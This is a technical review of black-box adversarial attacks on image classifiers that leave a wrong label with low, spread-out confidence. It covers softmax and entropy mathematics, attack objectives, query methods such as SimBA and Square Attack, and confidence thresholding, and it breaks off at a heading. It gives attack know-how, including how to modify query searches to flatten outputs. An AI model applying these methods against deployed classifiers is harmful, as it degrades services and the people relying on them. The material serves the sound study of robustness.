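# Adversarial images that leave a classifier wrong and unsure: black-box attacks, detection, transfer and benchmarks

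## Confidence, wrong labels and what a black-box attacker can see

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that somebody has altered, usually too faintly for a person to notice, so that the classifier assigns it to the wrong class. In the best-known cases, the classifier assigns the wrong class with very high confidence. *Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Li, 2018) reproduces the textbook case, in which a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after an attacker adds a faint pattern of noise.

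A smaller group of studies examines a different outcome, in which the label is wrong and the score is also low because the probability is spread over many classes. Outside the laboratory, an attacker usually cannot look inside the classifier and must either send it images and read its outputs or practise on a substitute model. The papers use a confusing set of names for these attacks (underconfidence, calibration, uncertainty and confusion attacks). Many of them study images that the classifier still labels correctly but with low confidence, so a few definitions are needed to distinguish the two outcomes.

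### From logits to confidence

A classifier with K classes ends in K numbers, the logits, one per class. A logit can be negative and has no fixed scale, so the softmax function converts the whole set into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zₖ is the logit of class k and the sum runs over all K classes. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. Only the gaps between logits matter. Adding 5 to all of them leaves the probabilities where they were, while a lead of one unit over another class makes a class about 2.7 times as probable as its rival.

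*Confidence* is the largest of these probabilities, whether or not it belongs to the correct class. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) calls it the softmax response and uses it only to rank predictions, noting that some authors object, on calibration grounds, to reading it as a true probability. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) defines a model as well calibrated if a fraction q of its predictions with confidence q are correct. Softmax alone does not guarantee this, as the gibbon example shows.

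The *margin* is the logit of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the logit of the true class, so a positive margin means an error. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the margin also equals the natural logarithm of the wrong class's probability divided by the true class's. Anyone who has the probabilities and knows the true class can therefore calculate it.

*Entropy* measures how evenly the probability lies over the classes:

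H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to measure uncertainty. It gives zero when one class has all the probability and log K when all K classes are equally probable, which is 2.30 for ten classes with natural logarithms. Neither entropy nor confidence depends on which class is the true one.

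### How much the picture may change

Attackers work within a *perturbation budget*, written ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where δ is the change to the picture, p specifies how to measure its size, and ε is the limit. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) sets out the usual measures. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel value. L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value.

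*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) uses typical limits on the attacker's changes. It evaluates classifiers trained to withstand an L-infinity change of 8/255 or an L2 change of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values between 0 and 1. The L-infinity limit lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, for a total L2 change of up to about 1.74. An L2 limit of 0.5 moves each value by little more than 2 steps if the change is spread evenly, but it also lets an attacker shift a single value by half the full range. An attack's success rate under one limit is therefore a poor guide to its success rate under the other.

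Serban and colleagues define the attacker's task as finding the smallest change that gives a correctly classified picture a different label. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) review 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"). They mostly fix the budget ε in advance and ask whether some change within it produces a label different from the true one. The choice of definition affects the classifier's confidence, because a search for the smallest change stops as soon as a wrong class takes a slight lead, whereas a fixed budget may leave room for further changes in a direction set by the attacker's objective.

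### Three wrong answers to the same picture

Suppose a classifier has ten classes and an attacker has succeeded in making it mislabel a picture. The probabilities could look like any of these:

| Output | Leading wrong class | True class | Each of the other eight | Confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident error | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.00375 | 0.95 | 3.86 | 0.29 |
| Boundary example | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.00125 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
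| Low-confidence misclassification | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.0875 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 2.26 |

To produce the low-confidence misclassification in the bottom row, an attacker has to flatten the entire output, which takes more than pushing a boundary example a little further. With the logits of the eight bystander classes set to zero, the leading wrong class in the boundary example has a logit of 6.01 and the true class 5.95. In the low-confidence misclassification the same two logits are 0.78 and 0.23, so all ten classes lie within one unit of each other. The margin between the top two classes doesn't measure this flatness, since it is much smaller in the boundary example. Entropy is a better measure, because it is 0.76 in the boundary example, barely above that of a coin toss (0.69), and 98% of the maximum in the low-confidence misclassification.

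Confidence alone shows that probability is spread over many classes only when it is very low. If the top probability is 0.19, at least six classes must share the total, because five classes at 0.19 or less add up to at most 0.95. If it is 0.51, the remaining 0.49 could all go to one other class, for an entropy of 0.69, or be split evenly among nine, for an entropy of 1.77. A study that reports only that average confidence fell to about a half therefore hasn't shown that the probability spread over many classes.

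Swapping two numbers in the bottom row gives the true class 0.19 and the leading wrong class 0.11. Confidence stays at 0.19 and entropy at 2.26, but the margin changes sign, to −0.55, and the label is now correct. A successful *underconfidence attack* produces this result, and no measurement that ignores the true class can distinguish it from a low-confidence misclassification.

### What the attacker wants

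*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) gives an early and much-copied list of attackers' goals. *Confidence reduction* lowers the classifier's confidence, making the class ambiguous. *Misclassification* changes the label to any other class. *Targeted misclassification* produces an input, possibly meaningless noise, that the classifier puts into a class the attacker chooses. *Source/target misclassification* makes the classifier put a specific picture into a specific class.

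Low-confidence misclassification combines the first two goals on the list, confidence reduction and misclassification. The list allows this combination but does not name it, and neither do later surveys. Serban and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the literature on adversarial examples had not explored confidence reduction at all. *Relationship between Uncertainty in DNNs and Adversarial Attacks* (Ogonna, Adeniran and Adeyemo, 2024) illustrates confidence reduction with a dog that the network recognises less confidently, and misclassification with a dog that it labels a cat with high confidence. Neither example covers a dog labelled a cat with a confidence of only 0.19.

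Much of the work that followed holds the label fixed. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, lower the model's confidence in right answers and raise it in wrong ones. If a perturbation changes the predicted label, they shrink the perturbation and try again. They keep the label fixed because an operator who monitors accuracy will notice nothing, and because a perturbation that stays on one side of the decision boundary can be smaller than one that crosses it. An attacker who also wants the label to be wrong gives up both advantages. Obadinma and colleagues impose the same constraint, but they also attack images that the model had already mislabelled. An underconfidence attack on one of those images produces a wrong answer with low confidence, but the attack did not cause the error.

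*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) defines an attack that raises uncertainty whether or not the prediction is correct, and the 2024 paper by Ledda's group keeps that definition. Such an attack may change the predicted class of some images and not others, so studies need to report the share of labels that became wrong alongside any rise in entropy. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) considers a different threat, in which the institution that owns the model lowers the model's confidence for chosen groups of inputs to have an excuse for turning people away.

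### What the attacker can see

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorted attacks by the information they use. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still uses much the same division in its guide to attacks on machine learning.

An attacker with *full access* (white-box access) knows the network's structure and weights. They can therefore compute gradients, which measure how each logit responds to a small change in each pixel. With these, they can push the output towards any differentiable goal, including high entropy. NIST justifies studying such a strong attacker as a test of the worst case.

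In a *score-based attack*, the attacker has no access to the gradients. They submit a picture, read the probabilities, alter the picture and submit it again. Many methods estimate the gradient from the differences in the probabilities. If the reply covers all the classes, an attacker who knows the true one can compute confidence, margin and entropy for every attempt. Often the reply is shorter. Suya and colleagues treat "top-k" access, where the service returns scores for only the k likeliest classes, as a separate level of access. A later paper with the same short title, *SoK* (2026), does the same in its study of attackers who collude at different points of a machine-learning pipeline. With k = 1, the attacker can see the confidence but not how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. Suya and colleagues found only one published attack designed for top-k replies, although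 they consider such replies the most likely case for deployed services.

In a *decision-based attack*, the attacker sees only the predicted label. All three rows of the table look identical to this attacker because each has the same wrong label. The attacker can confirm the misclassification but not the low confidence, unless the system visibly refuses to answer when it is unsure. Whether an attacker also sees scores depends on the product. Brendel and colleagues considered label-only access the realistic case, arguing that deployed systems rarely reveal scores. Suya and colleagues disagree, citing Google's Cloud Vision service, which returns scores for its most likely labels, and Clarifai, which returns them for up to 200 classes.

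The last route is a *substitute model*. The attacker trains or downloads a classifier for the same task, uses full access to it to make the adversarial image, and sends that image to the real target. The attacker can measure confidence and entropy on the substitute, but a flat output there doesn't guarantee a similarly flat output on the target, and a wrong label from the target doesn't show that its output was flat.

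Some attacks combine these categories. Suya and colleagues call an attack hybrid if it uses both a substitute model and queries to the target. The black-box version of Galil and El-Yaniv's method is hybrid because it takes gradients from a group of other networks and queries the target only for its label, to check that the label has not changed. Queries cost money, run into rate limits and can arouse suspicion, so attackers with the same kind of access may differ considerably in how many queries they can make.

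### When the system may decline to answer

Low confidence has consequences only if somebody acts on it. The usual method is *confidence thresholding*, in which the operator picks a value θ and the system answers only when its confidence is at least θ. It rejects all other inputs or passes them to a person. *SelectiveNet* (2019) traces this reject option to work by Chow in 1957. Geifman and El-Yaniv describe such a system by its *coverage*, the share of inputs it answers, and its *selective risk*, the error rate among those answers.

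Raising θ normally lowers both risk and coverage. In an example from Galil and El-Yaniv, a network with about 95% accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set has a selective risk of about 0.5% when it answers only the 80% of pictures on which it is most confident. Geifman and El-Yaniv choose θ so that the risk stays, with high probability, under a limit the user sets. Their guarantee assumes that new pictures come from the same distribution as those used to choose θ, and an attacker breaks that assumption.

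With θ at 0.5, the system in the ten-class example would accept the confident error and the boundary example and reject the low-confidence misclassification. At 0.6 it would reject the boundary example too. Confident errors and low-confidence misclassifications therefore mainly affect different measures. If the system answers 800 of 1,000 pictures and gets 4 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 0.5%. An attacker who turns 100 of the correct answers into confident errors leaves coverage unchanged but raises selective risk to 13%. If the attacker turns the same 100 into low-confidence misclassifications, selective risk rises only to 0.57%, but coverage drops to 70% and another 100 pictures need other handling. A system without a threshold would act on the wrong labels in both cases.

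An attacker might want to make a classifier unsure so that the system refuses legitimate inputs or overwhelms the people who review the refusals. In an example from the 2024 paper by Ledda and colleagues, uncertainty leads a hospital to order further analyses that patients do not need. Users who keep getting unsure answers may also stop trusting the system and disregard its output, which is why Ledda and colleagues classify such attacks as a threat to availability in their 2023 paper.

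There is little evidence from deployed systems. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing-page detector that sends inputs it marks as uncertain to security analysts. Among 4,600 of these inputs, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. Because the researchers sampled only uncertain inputs, the count cannot show whether any attackers wanted the detector to be uncertain or had tried and failed to get a page past it.

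## What the mathematics allows: how the attacker's objective shapes the output

The softmax formula alone determines how low the confidence of a wrong answer can go, how evenly the remaining probability can be spread over the other classes, and which classes gain the probability that each attack objective removes from the true class. These results need no experiment, but they assume that an attacker can set the logits at will, whereas real attackers can only change pixels.

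### The lowest confidence and the highest entropy

A classifier's K class probabilities add up to one, so their average is 1/K. The largest is therefore at least 1/K, and equals it only when all the classes tie. A wrong label must have confidence above 1/K, but the margin can be arbitrarily small. This lower limit is 0.1 for ten classes and 0.001 for a thousand. With two classes, the predicted class always has a probability of at least half, so a two-class system can be both wrong and unsure only on a boundary example.

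To find the largest entropy at a given confidence c, split the entropy into two parts:

H = h(c) + (1 − c) · H_rest

where h(c) = −c log c − (1 − c) log(1 − c) is the entropy of the two-way choice between the leading class and all the others, and H_rest is the entropy among those others once their probabilities have been rescaled to add up to one. Fixing c fixes h(c). H_rest is largest when the other K − 1 classes are equally probable, which makes it log(K − 1). The maximum is therefore

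H = −c log c − (1 − c) log((1 − c)/(K − 1))

*Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* (Sason and Verdú, 2017) proves this bound and shows that only an even split of the remaining probability reaches it. For ten classes and a confidence of 0.2, each of the other nine classes has 0.089, and the two terms are 0.32 and 1.94, for a total of 2.26 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) out of a possible 2.30. The true class can be any of those nine, so at a fixed confidence, making the label wrong does not lower the maximum entropy.

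Sason and Verdú show that entropy at a given confidence is smallest when as many classes as possible share the top probability and one more takes whatever is left. At a confidence of 0.2, that means five classes with 0.2 each and an entropy of log 5, or 1.61. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, give the same maximum entropy, but for the minimum they put all the remaining probability on one other class. That is correct only when the confidence is at least a half. At 0.2, the other class would get 0.8 and become the leading class, and the entropy would be 0.50.

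A confidence of 0.2 thus limits the entropy to between 1.61 and 2.26 nats, a range of 0.65, whereas a confidence near 0.5 allows a range of about 1.1 nats, which is close to the maximum. In *ACPO*, a paper on training language models, Xie, You and colleagues (2026) calculate that the range is at most 1.10 nats for ten options. Reporting entropy alongside confidence is therefore most useful when confidence is near 0.5.

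### Where each objective sends the probability

Suppose an attacker could adjust the logits directly and took a small step in the direction that improves the objective fastest. The table gives the change in each logit, up to a common factor. In it, pⱼ is the probability of class j, t is the true class and u is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes probability 1/K.

| Objective | Change in the logits | Where the freed probability goes | Is the label certain to be wrong? |
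|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the true class's probability, or raise cross-entropy | True class down by 1 − pₜ, every wrong class up by its own pⱼ | Mostly to wrong classes that are already likely | Only when the loss exceeds log K |
| Raise the margin | Leading wrong class up by 1, true class down by 1 | To the leading wrong class | Yes, once the margin is positive |
| Raise entropy, or lower the divergence of p from u | −pⱼ(log pⱼ + H) | To every class with less than e^(−H) | No |
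| Lower the divergence of u from p | 1/K − pⱼ | To every class with less than 1/K | No |
| Match a chosen mixture q of wrong classes | qⱼ − pⱼ | To every class below its target | Yes, once the match is close enough |
| Raise entropy while holding the margin above a positive value | As for entropy, plus a correction whenever the margin is too small | To most of the wrong classes | Yes, if the attack meets the condition |

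Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is −log pₜ. It rises exactly when the true class's probability falls, so the two objectives in the first row have the same optimum. Their gradients differ only by a factor of pₜ.

Neither objective depends on how the wrong classes divide the freed probability, but the division is far from even. Suppose a classifier gives a picture 0.90 on the true class, 0.05 on one wrong class and 0.00625 on each of the other eight. Lowering only the true logit until the true class has almost no probability leaves the ratios among the rest unchanged, so the runner-up ends with about 0.5 and the others with about 0.0625 each. Following the cross-entropy gradient favours the runner-up even more, because it also raises the runner-up's logit eight times as fast as each of the others. Raising cross-entropy therefore tends to produce a confident error. In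 practice the favoured classes are often predictable. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) found that attacks on 19 CIFAR-10 models mostly confused pairs such as cats with dogs and cars with trucks.

### When a higher loss is not an error

*On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) proves that a label is correct whenever the cross-entropy loss is below log 2, or about 0.69, because the true class then has more than half the probability. *A priori estimates for classification problems using neural networks* (2020) uses the equivalent fact that every wrong answer has a loss of at least log 2. With K classes, a loss above log K guarantees an error, because the true class would have a probability of at least 1/K if it ranked first.

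When the loss is between log 2 and log K, it does not determine whether the predicted label is correct. This range is 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and 0.69 to 6.91 for a thousand. It disappears with two classes, because any probability taken from the true class goes to the only wrong one. *Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2022) proves that equivalence for two classes and gives a counterexample with three.

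Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, has an example that falls inside the range. With ten classes and a small offset of 0.01, it compares these two outputs:

| Output | True class | One wrong class | Each of the other eight | Label | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly uniform | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | Correct | 2.21 |
| Real error | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | Wrong | 0.71 |

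An attacker who could reach both outputs and chose between them by cross-entropy would pick the first and miss the misclassification in the second. The first output is almost ideal for an underconfidence attack, because its entropy is within 0.001 of the maximum. It is not a low-confidence misclassification, because the correct class still has the highest probability, but swapping the 0.11 and 0.09 would make it one.

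Robey's conclusion that an attacker maximising cross-entropy will always prefer the nearly uniform output holds only for a choice between these two outputs. If the attacker could push the true class below 0.10, the loss would pass 2.30 and the label would have to be wrong. The failure matters when the budget is too tight to push the true class that low. It matters more with many classes, since with a thousand classes the true class must fall below 0.001 before the loss guarantees a wrong label.

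The margin has no such undecided range. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, the paper behind that chapter of the thesis, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) prove that maximising the margin over every wrong class and every permitted perturbation finds an error if one exists. If the maximum isn't positive, no error exists. The proof relies on finding the true maximum, which a gradient search through a neural network may miss. Their attack runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the best result, so it needs nine searches per picture on CIFAR-10 and would need 999 with a thousand classes. They measure whether labels are wrong, but not how confident the classifier is in them.

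The margin involves only two classes, which is a weakness for an attacker who wants low confidence. Every step raises one wrong logit and lowers the true one, with no direct effect on the other logits. A search that continues past the boundary ends in a confident error, but stopping as soon as the margin turns positive does nothing to bring the other classes level with the top one.

### What the entropy gradient pushes up and down

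Entropy does involve every class. Its gradient follows from the softmax derivative: raising logit j changes the probability of class k by pₖ(1 − pⱼ) if k is j, and by −pₖpⱼ otherwise. Putting this into the definition of entropy gives

∂H/∂zⱼ = −pⱼ(log pⱼ + 1) + pⱼ Σₖ pₖ(log pₖ + 1)

The last sum equals 1 − H. The ones cancel, leaving

∂H/∂zⱼ = −pⱼ(log pⱼ + H)

*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) derives the formula this way for language models, where the "classes" are possible next words. *STARE* (2026), also about language models, writes it as pⱼ(−log pⱼ − H). Here −log pⱼ is the surprisal of class j, which is large for improbable classes, and entropy is the average surprisal. Raising entropy therefore lowers the logits of classes with below-average surprisal, those with probability above e^(−H), and raises the logits of the rest, with the changes adding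 up to zero.

In the previous section's boundary example, the dividing line is at 0.47. The leading wrong class (0.51) and the true class (0.48) are both above it, so both go down. The gradient is −0.046 for the wrong class, −0.014 for the true class and +0.007 for each of the other eight. Following it flattens the output, which the margin doesn't do, but also shrinks the wrong class's lead, because the wrong class falls more than three times as fast as the true class.

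The problem is worse when the classifier starts with the correct answer. Two classes with equal probability have equal entropy gradients, so if two classes ever became equally probable, a continuous climb in entropy would keep them equal, and neither could overtake the other. An attacker who changed the logits in this way would approach the uniform distribution with the true class still the most probable. Real attacks take finite steps and change pixels, which affect all the logits together, so some labels do flip. However, the objective does not favour those flips, and it would reward a flip from wrong to right just as much.

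Replacing entropy with a distance from the uniform distribution u doesn't help. The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose value depends on which distribution comes first. With p first, it equals log K − H, an identity Sason and Verdú use, so lowering it is the same as raising entropy.

Minimizing the KL divergence from the uniform distribution u to the output p has the same optimum as maximizing entropy, but a different gradient. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) includes a lemma showing that when an attack reduces the cross-entropy between a target distribution q and p, the change in logit j is qⱼ − pⱼ. For a uniform target over K classes, this is 1/K − pⱼ. The two gradients differ greatly when the classifier is very confident. If the true class has probability 0.999999 and nine wrong classes share the remainder equally, the entropy gradient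 on the true class's logit is about −0.000016, while the uniform target gives about −0.9. An attacker who relies on entropy may therefore make almost no progress at first on such a picture. Neither objective favours a wrong label, because both treat all classes alike.

### Adding a condition on the label

One remedy is to choose a target that is itself a low-confidence misclassification. Let the target q put 0.2 on one wrong class, 0.1 on each of the other eight wrong classes and nothing on the true class, for an entropy of 2.16 nats. If the network's output p gives the true class at least as much probability as the chosen wrong class, the divergence from q to p is at least 0.2 × log 2, or 0.139 nats. Any output closer to the target than that therefore has a wrong label. The drawback is that the attacker must choose the leading class and fix every other share in advance, even if the network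 would more easily produce some other flat mixture.

The output also depends on which mixture of classes the attacker chooses. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) describes an attack that raises two wrong classes together. An even split between two classes gives a confidence near 0.5 and an entropy of only about 0.69, and the logits may be very large.

The other remedy leaves the mixture open and adds a margin condition to entropy:

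maximise H(p) subject to max_{j≠t} zⱼ − zₜ ≥ κ

where κ is a positive number the attacker picks. Underconfidence attacks already have a similar structure. Ledda and colleagues write Galil and El-Yaniv's method as minimising the probability of the predicted class on condition that it stays on top. Requiring a wrong class to be on top instead turns an underconfidence attack into a search for low-confidence misclassifications.

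The condition lowers the maximum entropy only slightly. With ten classes and κ = 1, the highest-entropy output that meets it has probability 0.134 on the leading wrong class, 0.049 on the true class and 0.102 on each of the others. The wrong class is e, or about 2.7, times as probable as the true one, but the entropy is 2.28, which is 99% of the maximum without the condition. The reduction shrinks to zero as κ approaches zero.

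An attacker can include the condition as a penalty by maximising the single score H − λ · max(0, κ − margin), where H is the entropy and λ sets the weight of the penalty. While the margin is below κ, the penalty adds λ to the gradient of the leading wrong logit and subtracts λ from that of the true logit. Once the margin reaches κ, the penalty is zero and the score is just the entropy. At the optimum just described, the entropy term pushes the two logits together with a gradient of only 0.036 on each, so any λ above 0.036 is enough to maintain the condition there. A larger λ may still help earlier in the search, when the true class is far ahead.

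### Multiplying the logits changes confidence but not the label

All these figures depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number s doesn't change their order or the label, but it raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power s. If a single class has the highest logit, its confidence approaches one as s grows and 1/K as s shrinks towards zero.

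The three wrong answers in the previous section's table show how much this matters:

| Output | Original confidence | Logits × 10 | Logits ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident error | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Boundary example | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Low-confidence misclassification | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

A tenfold change in the scale of the logits turns a confident error into a low-confidence one, or the reverse, without changing the image. It can also change which of two images the classifier labels with more confidence. In the bottom two rows, the boundary example starts with much higher confidence than the other image, but at ten times the scale its confidence is much lower, because its two leading logits are so close together.

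Training does not determine the scale of the logits. Once a classifier labels every training picture correctly, multiplying its logits by a large enough number brings the cross-entropy as close to zero as one likes, and *A priori estimates for classification problems using neural networks* notes that the loss therefore has no minimiser. The final scale depends on such things as when training stops. Temperature scaling, a standard calibration method, divides the logits by a constant chosen on held-out data. Xu and colleagues point out that this preserves the ranking of the classes in a single pass through a network but not necessarily in systems that average the probabilities from several passes, so the label such a system gives can change with the scale.

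Published models differ greatly in how confident their predictions are. Schwinn and colleagues found two whose confidence on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures never reached 0.51, while the most confident prediction of every other model was close to 1. A wrong answer at 0.4 from one of those two models is little evidence about the attack, and a threshold of 0.51 would also reject every clean picture. The scale of the logits also affects how well attacks work. On one of the two models, a full-access attack using cross-entropy left accuracy at 52%, and rescaling the logits inside the attacker's objective lowered it to 18%. These accuracy figures count every wrong label as an error, whatever its confidence.

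Changing the output function can have an even larger effect. *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality* (2022) trained the same network on handwritten digits with softmax and with an alternative called softRmax, then attacked both using a single gradient step. Under very large perturbations, the softmax network misclassified every picture with a confidence of 1, while the softRmax network's wrong answers had confidence near chance. This low-confidence misclassification came from the defender's choice of output function, not from an attacker seeking it.

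Comparing confidence across models therefore requires calibrating each model first, or at least reporting its confidence on clean pictures. A model calibrated on clean pictures may still be miscalibrated on attacked ones.

### From logits back to pixels

The formulas don't show whether a small perturbation can reach these outputs. A very small change δ to the image moves the logits by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of gradients, with one row per class and one column per pixel value (10 × 3,072 on CIFAR-10). If the rows are linearly independent, every combination of logit changes has some δ that produces it under this approximation. The perturbation budget limits how far the logits can move in that direction, and the approximation becomes less accurate as δ grows.

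The starting logits of the wrong classes also matter. If all nine were equal, lowering the true logit would be enough to flatten the output. But suppose a picture of a cat gives "dog" a logit four units above the other eight wrong classes. Removing "cat" entirely then leaves "dog" with a confidence of 0.87, so the attacker also has to lower the "dog" logit or raise the other eight. The paired confusions that Schwinn and colleagues observed suggest that such gaps are common.

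An early experiment indicates that controlling the shape of the output lowers image quality. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) forced adversarial CIFAR-10 images to produce outputs whose divergence from uniform was typical of clean images, and image quality declined. The goal was to make the outputs look normal, so the result doesn't show how much quality would decline if they were made flat.

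Ledda and colleagues use a measure closer to the question, the uncertainty span, which is the range of uncertainty an attacker can reach for a given image within a given budget. The upper end of the span is the highest entropy the attacker can reach, whatever label the classifier assigns. No low-confidence misclassification within that budget can exceed it, but even when the span is wide, the classifier may still label the image correctly at the point of highest entropy.

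## Query experiments: lowering and spreading confidence through black-box access

No published query attack appears designed to produce a wrong label with confidence spread over many classes, so the evidence on whether query access is enough to do this is indirect. Some attacks are designed only to produce a wrong label, some lower confidence without changing the label, and one raises several wrong classes above the true class. The main studies report success rates, query counts, average confidence or calibration error, but not entropy, so any estimate of how far these attacks spread the probability has to be based on their objectives and stopping rules.

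### Searching with returned scores

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced SimBA, a search that needs little more from each reply than the probability of the true class. The attacker first prepares a list of directions, which are small fixed patterns of change, all orthogonal to one another so that no step cancels or reinforces another. In the basic version, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. In a variant called SimBA-DCT, each is a smooth, low-frequency wave across the picture. The search then goes as follows:

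1. Pick an unused direction at random, add a small step along it to the current picture, and query the model.
2. If the true class's probability has fallen, keep the change.
3. If it hasn't, subtract the step instead, query again, and keep that change if the probability has fallen.
4. If neither helps, discard the direction.
5. Stop as soon as another class has the highest probability.

This takes about 1.4 to 1.5 queries per direction. Random directions work because, for most of them, either adding or subtracting the step lowers the true class's probability. This was true of 73% of the pixel directions and 98% of the wave directions that Guo and colleagues sampled. After T kept steps of size ε, the L2 change is exactly ε√T, so 400 steps of 0.2 give a change of 4. SimBA changed a ResNet-50 network's label for 98.6% of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes,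 using an average of 1,665 queries.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses the same trial and error with much larger changes. Under an L-infinity limit ε, the attack starts by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide that shift every colour value up or down by the full ε. Each iteration then resets each colour channel inside a randomly placed square to either +ε or −ε from the original, and keeps the change if it lowers the loss. The squares start at 5% of the picture's area and shrink on a fixed schedule.

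The default loss is the true class's logit minus the highest wrong logit, so lowering it raises the wrong class's margin over the true class. The attack stops at the first wrong label. With ε at 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, it failed on at most 0.3% of ImageNet pictures for each of three networks. The median number of queries was 24 on Inception v3, 11 on ResNet-50 and 1 on VGG-16. The initial stripes alone were therefore enough for at least half of the successes on VGG-16, before any score had guided the search.

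The SimBA and Square Attack papers both count any wrong label as a success, whatever its confidence. SimBA takes small steps, so it probably tends to stop just after the top class changes, when the margin is near zero. Square Attack's steps are large enough to go past this point and leave a wider margin.

An attack that only lowers the scores of the original labels can still produce a wrong answer with a higher score than the original. Guo and colleagues also attacked Google's Cloud Vision service by minimising the highest score among a picture's original top three labels. They succeeded on about 70% of 50 pictures within 5,000 calls. In one picture of camera equipment, the top label changed from "camera accessory" at 87% to "weapon" and "gun" at 94% each. The service's scores do not add up to one, so they have no entropy in the usual sense.

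### Replacing the objective

Neither search depends on its particular loss. At each step, the attacker compares one number before and after a change and keeps the better picture, a rule that *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes as common in query-based attacks. Changing the number changes which pictures survive. Suppose a ten-class model returns these probabilities for the current picture and for two candidates:

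| Picture | True class | Leading wrong class | Each of the other eight | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.0375 | −0.29 | 1.71 |
| Candidate A | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.02625 | 0.28 | 1.49 |
| Candidate B | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.41 | 1.91 |

SimBA would accept either candidate, because both lower the true class's probability. Square Attack with its default loss would accept only A. A search for high entropy would accept only B, and so would move away from a wrong label. The combined score from the previous section, which is entropy minus a penalty when the margin is too small, would accept both. With a required margin of 0.1 and a penalty weight of 1, it rises from 1.33 for the current picture to 1.49 for A and 1.40 for B.

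The stopping rule matters as much as the score. SimBA and Square Attack would both stop at A, with a confidence of 0.45. An attacker who wants a flat output has to continue from there with the combined score, which needs no extra queries per step if each reply covers all the classes. Continuing with the old loss would make the output less flat. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) found that ordinary adversarial examples tend to be confident errors, and that their entropy falls as the attack gets stronger.

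Square Attack looks better suited than SimBA to this two-stage task, because a change that helped to overturn the label may later hinder flattening the output. Square Attack can overwrite an old square with a new one. SimBA uses each direction once, and Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that it cannot undo a poor step because all later steps are orthogonal to that one.

### Why label-only attacks end at the boundary

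An attacker who sees only labels has no score to improve, so decision-based attacks usually minimise the size of the change to the image. Guo and colleagues explain that the Boundary Attack and a low-frequency version of it start from a perturbation so large that the label is sure to be wrong, then shrink it. *GSBAK* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer family of geometric attacks that start from a random point on the decision boundary and move along it to points nearer the original picture.

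Minimising the distance to the original image forces the margin towards zero, because any image well inside the region of wrong labels can be moved slightly closer to the original and still be misclassified.

The two leading classes can tie at 0.49 each or at 0.12 each, so a tie between them doesn't show how much probability the other classes receive. A tie between two classes imposes one equation on the picture, while a tie among all ten imposes nine, so the nearest point on the boundary is very likely to be one where only two classes tie. Nothing in the objective raises the other classes' probabilities to match. How much lower those probabilities are depends on the picture and on the scale of the logits, so a classifier with unusually flat outputs could still spread its confidence across many classes at that point.

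*DNNShield* (2022) gives an example that fits this account. It compares several adversarial versions of one picture, measuring confidence by how many standard deviations the top logit lies above the average logit. A version with little distortion scored 4.18 and a more distorted one scored 12, and going beyond 12 increased the distortion sharply. The less distorted version therefore had lower confidence, but its output was still far from flat.

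Label-only attacks are also expensive. In Guo and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, three of them averaged between 30,000 and 123,407 queries per picture.

### Calibration attacks: lower confidence, same label

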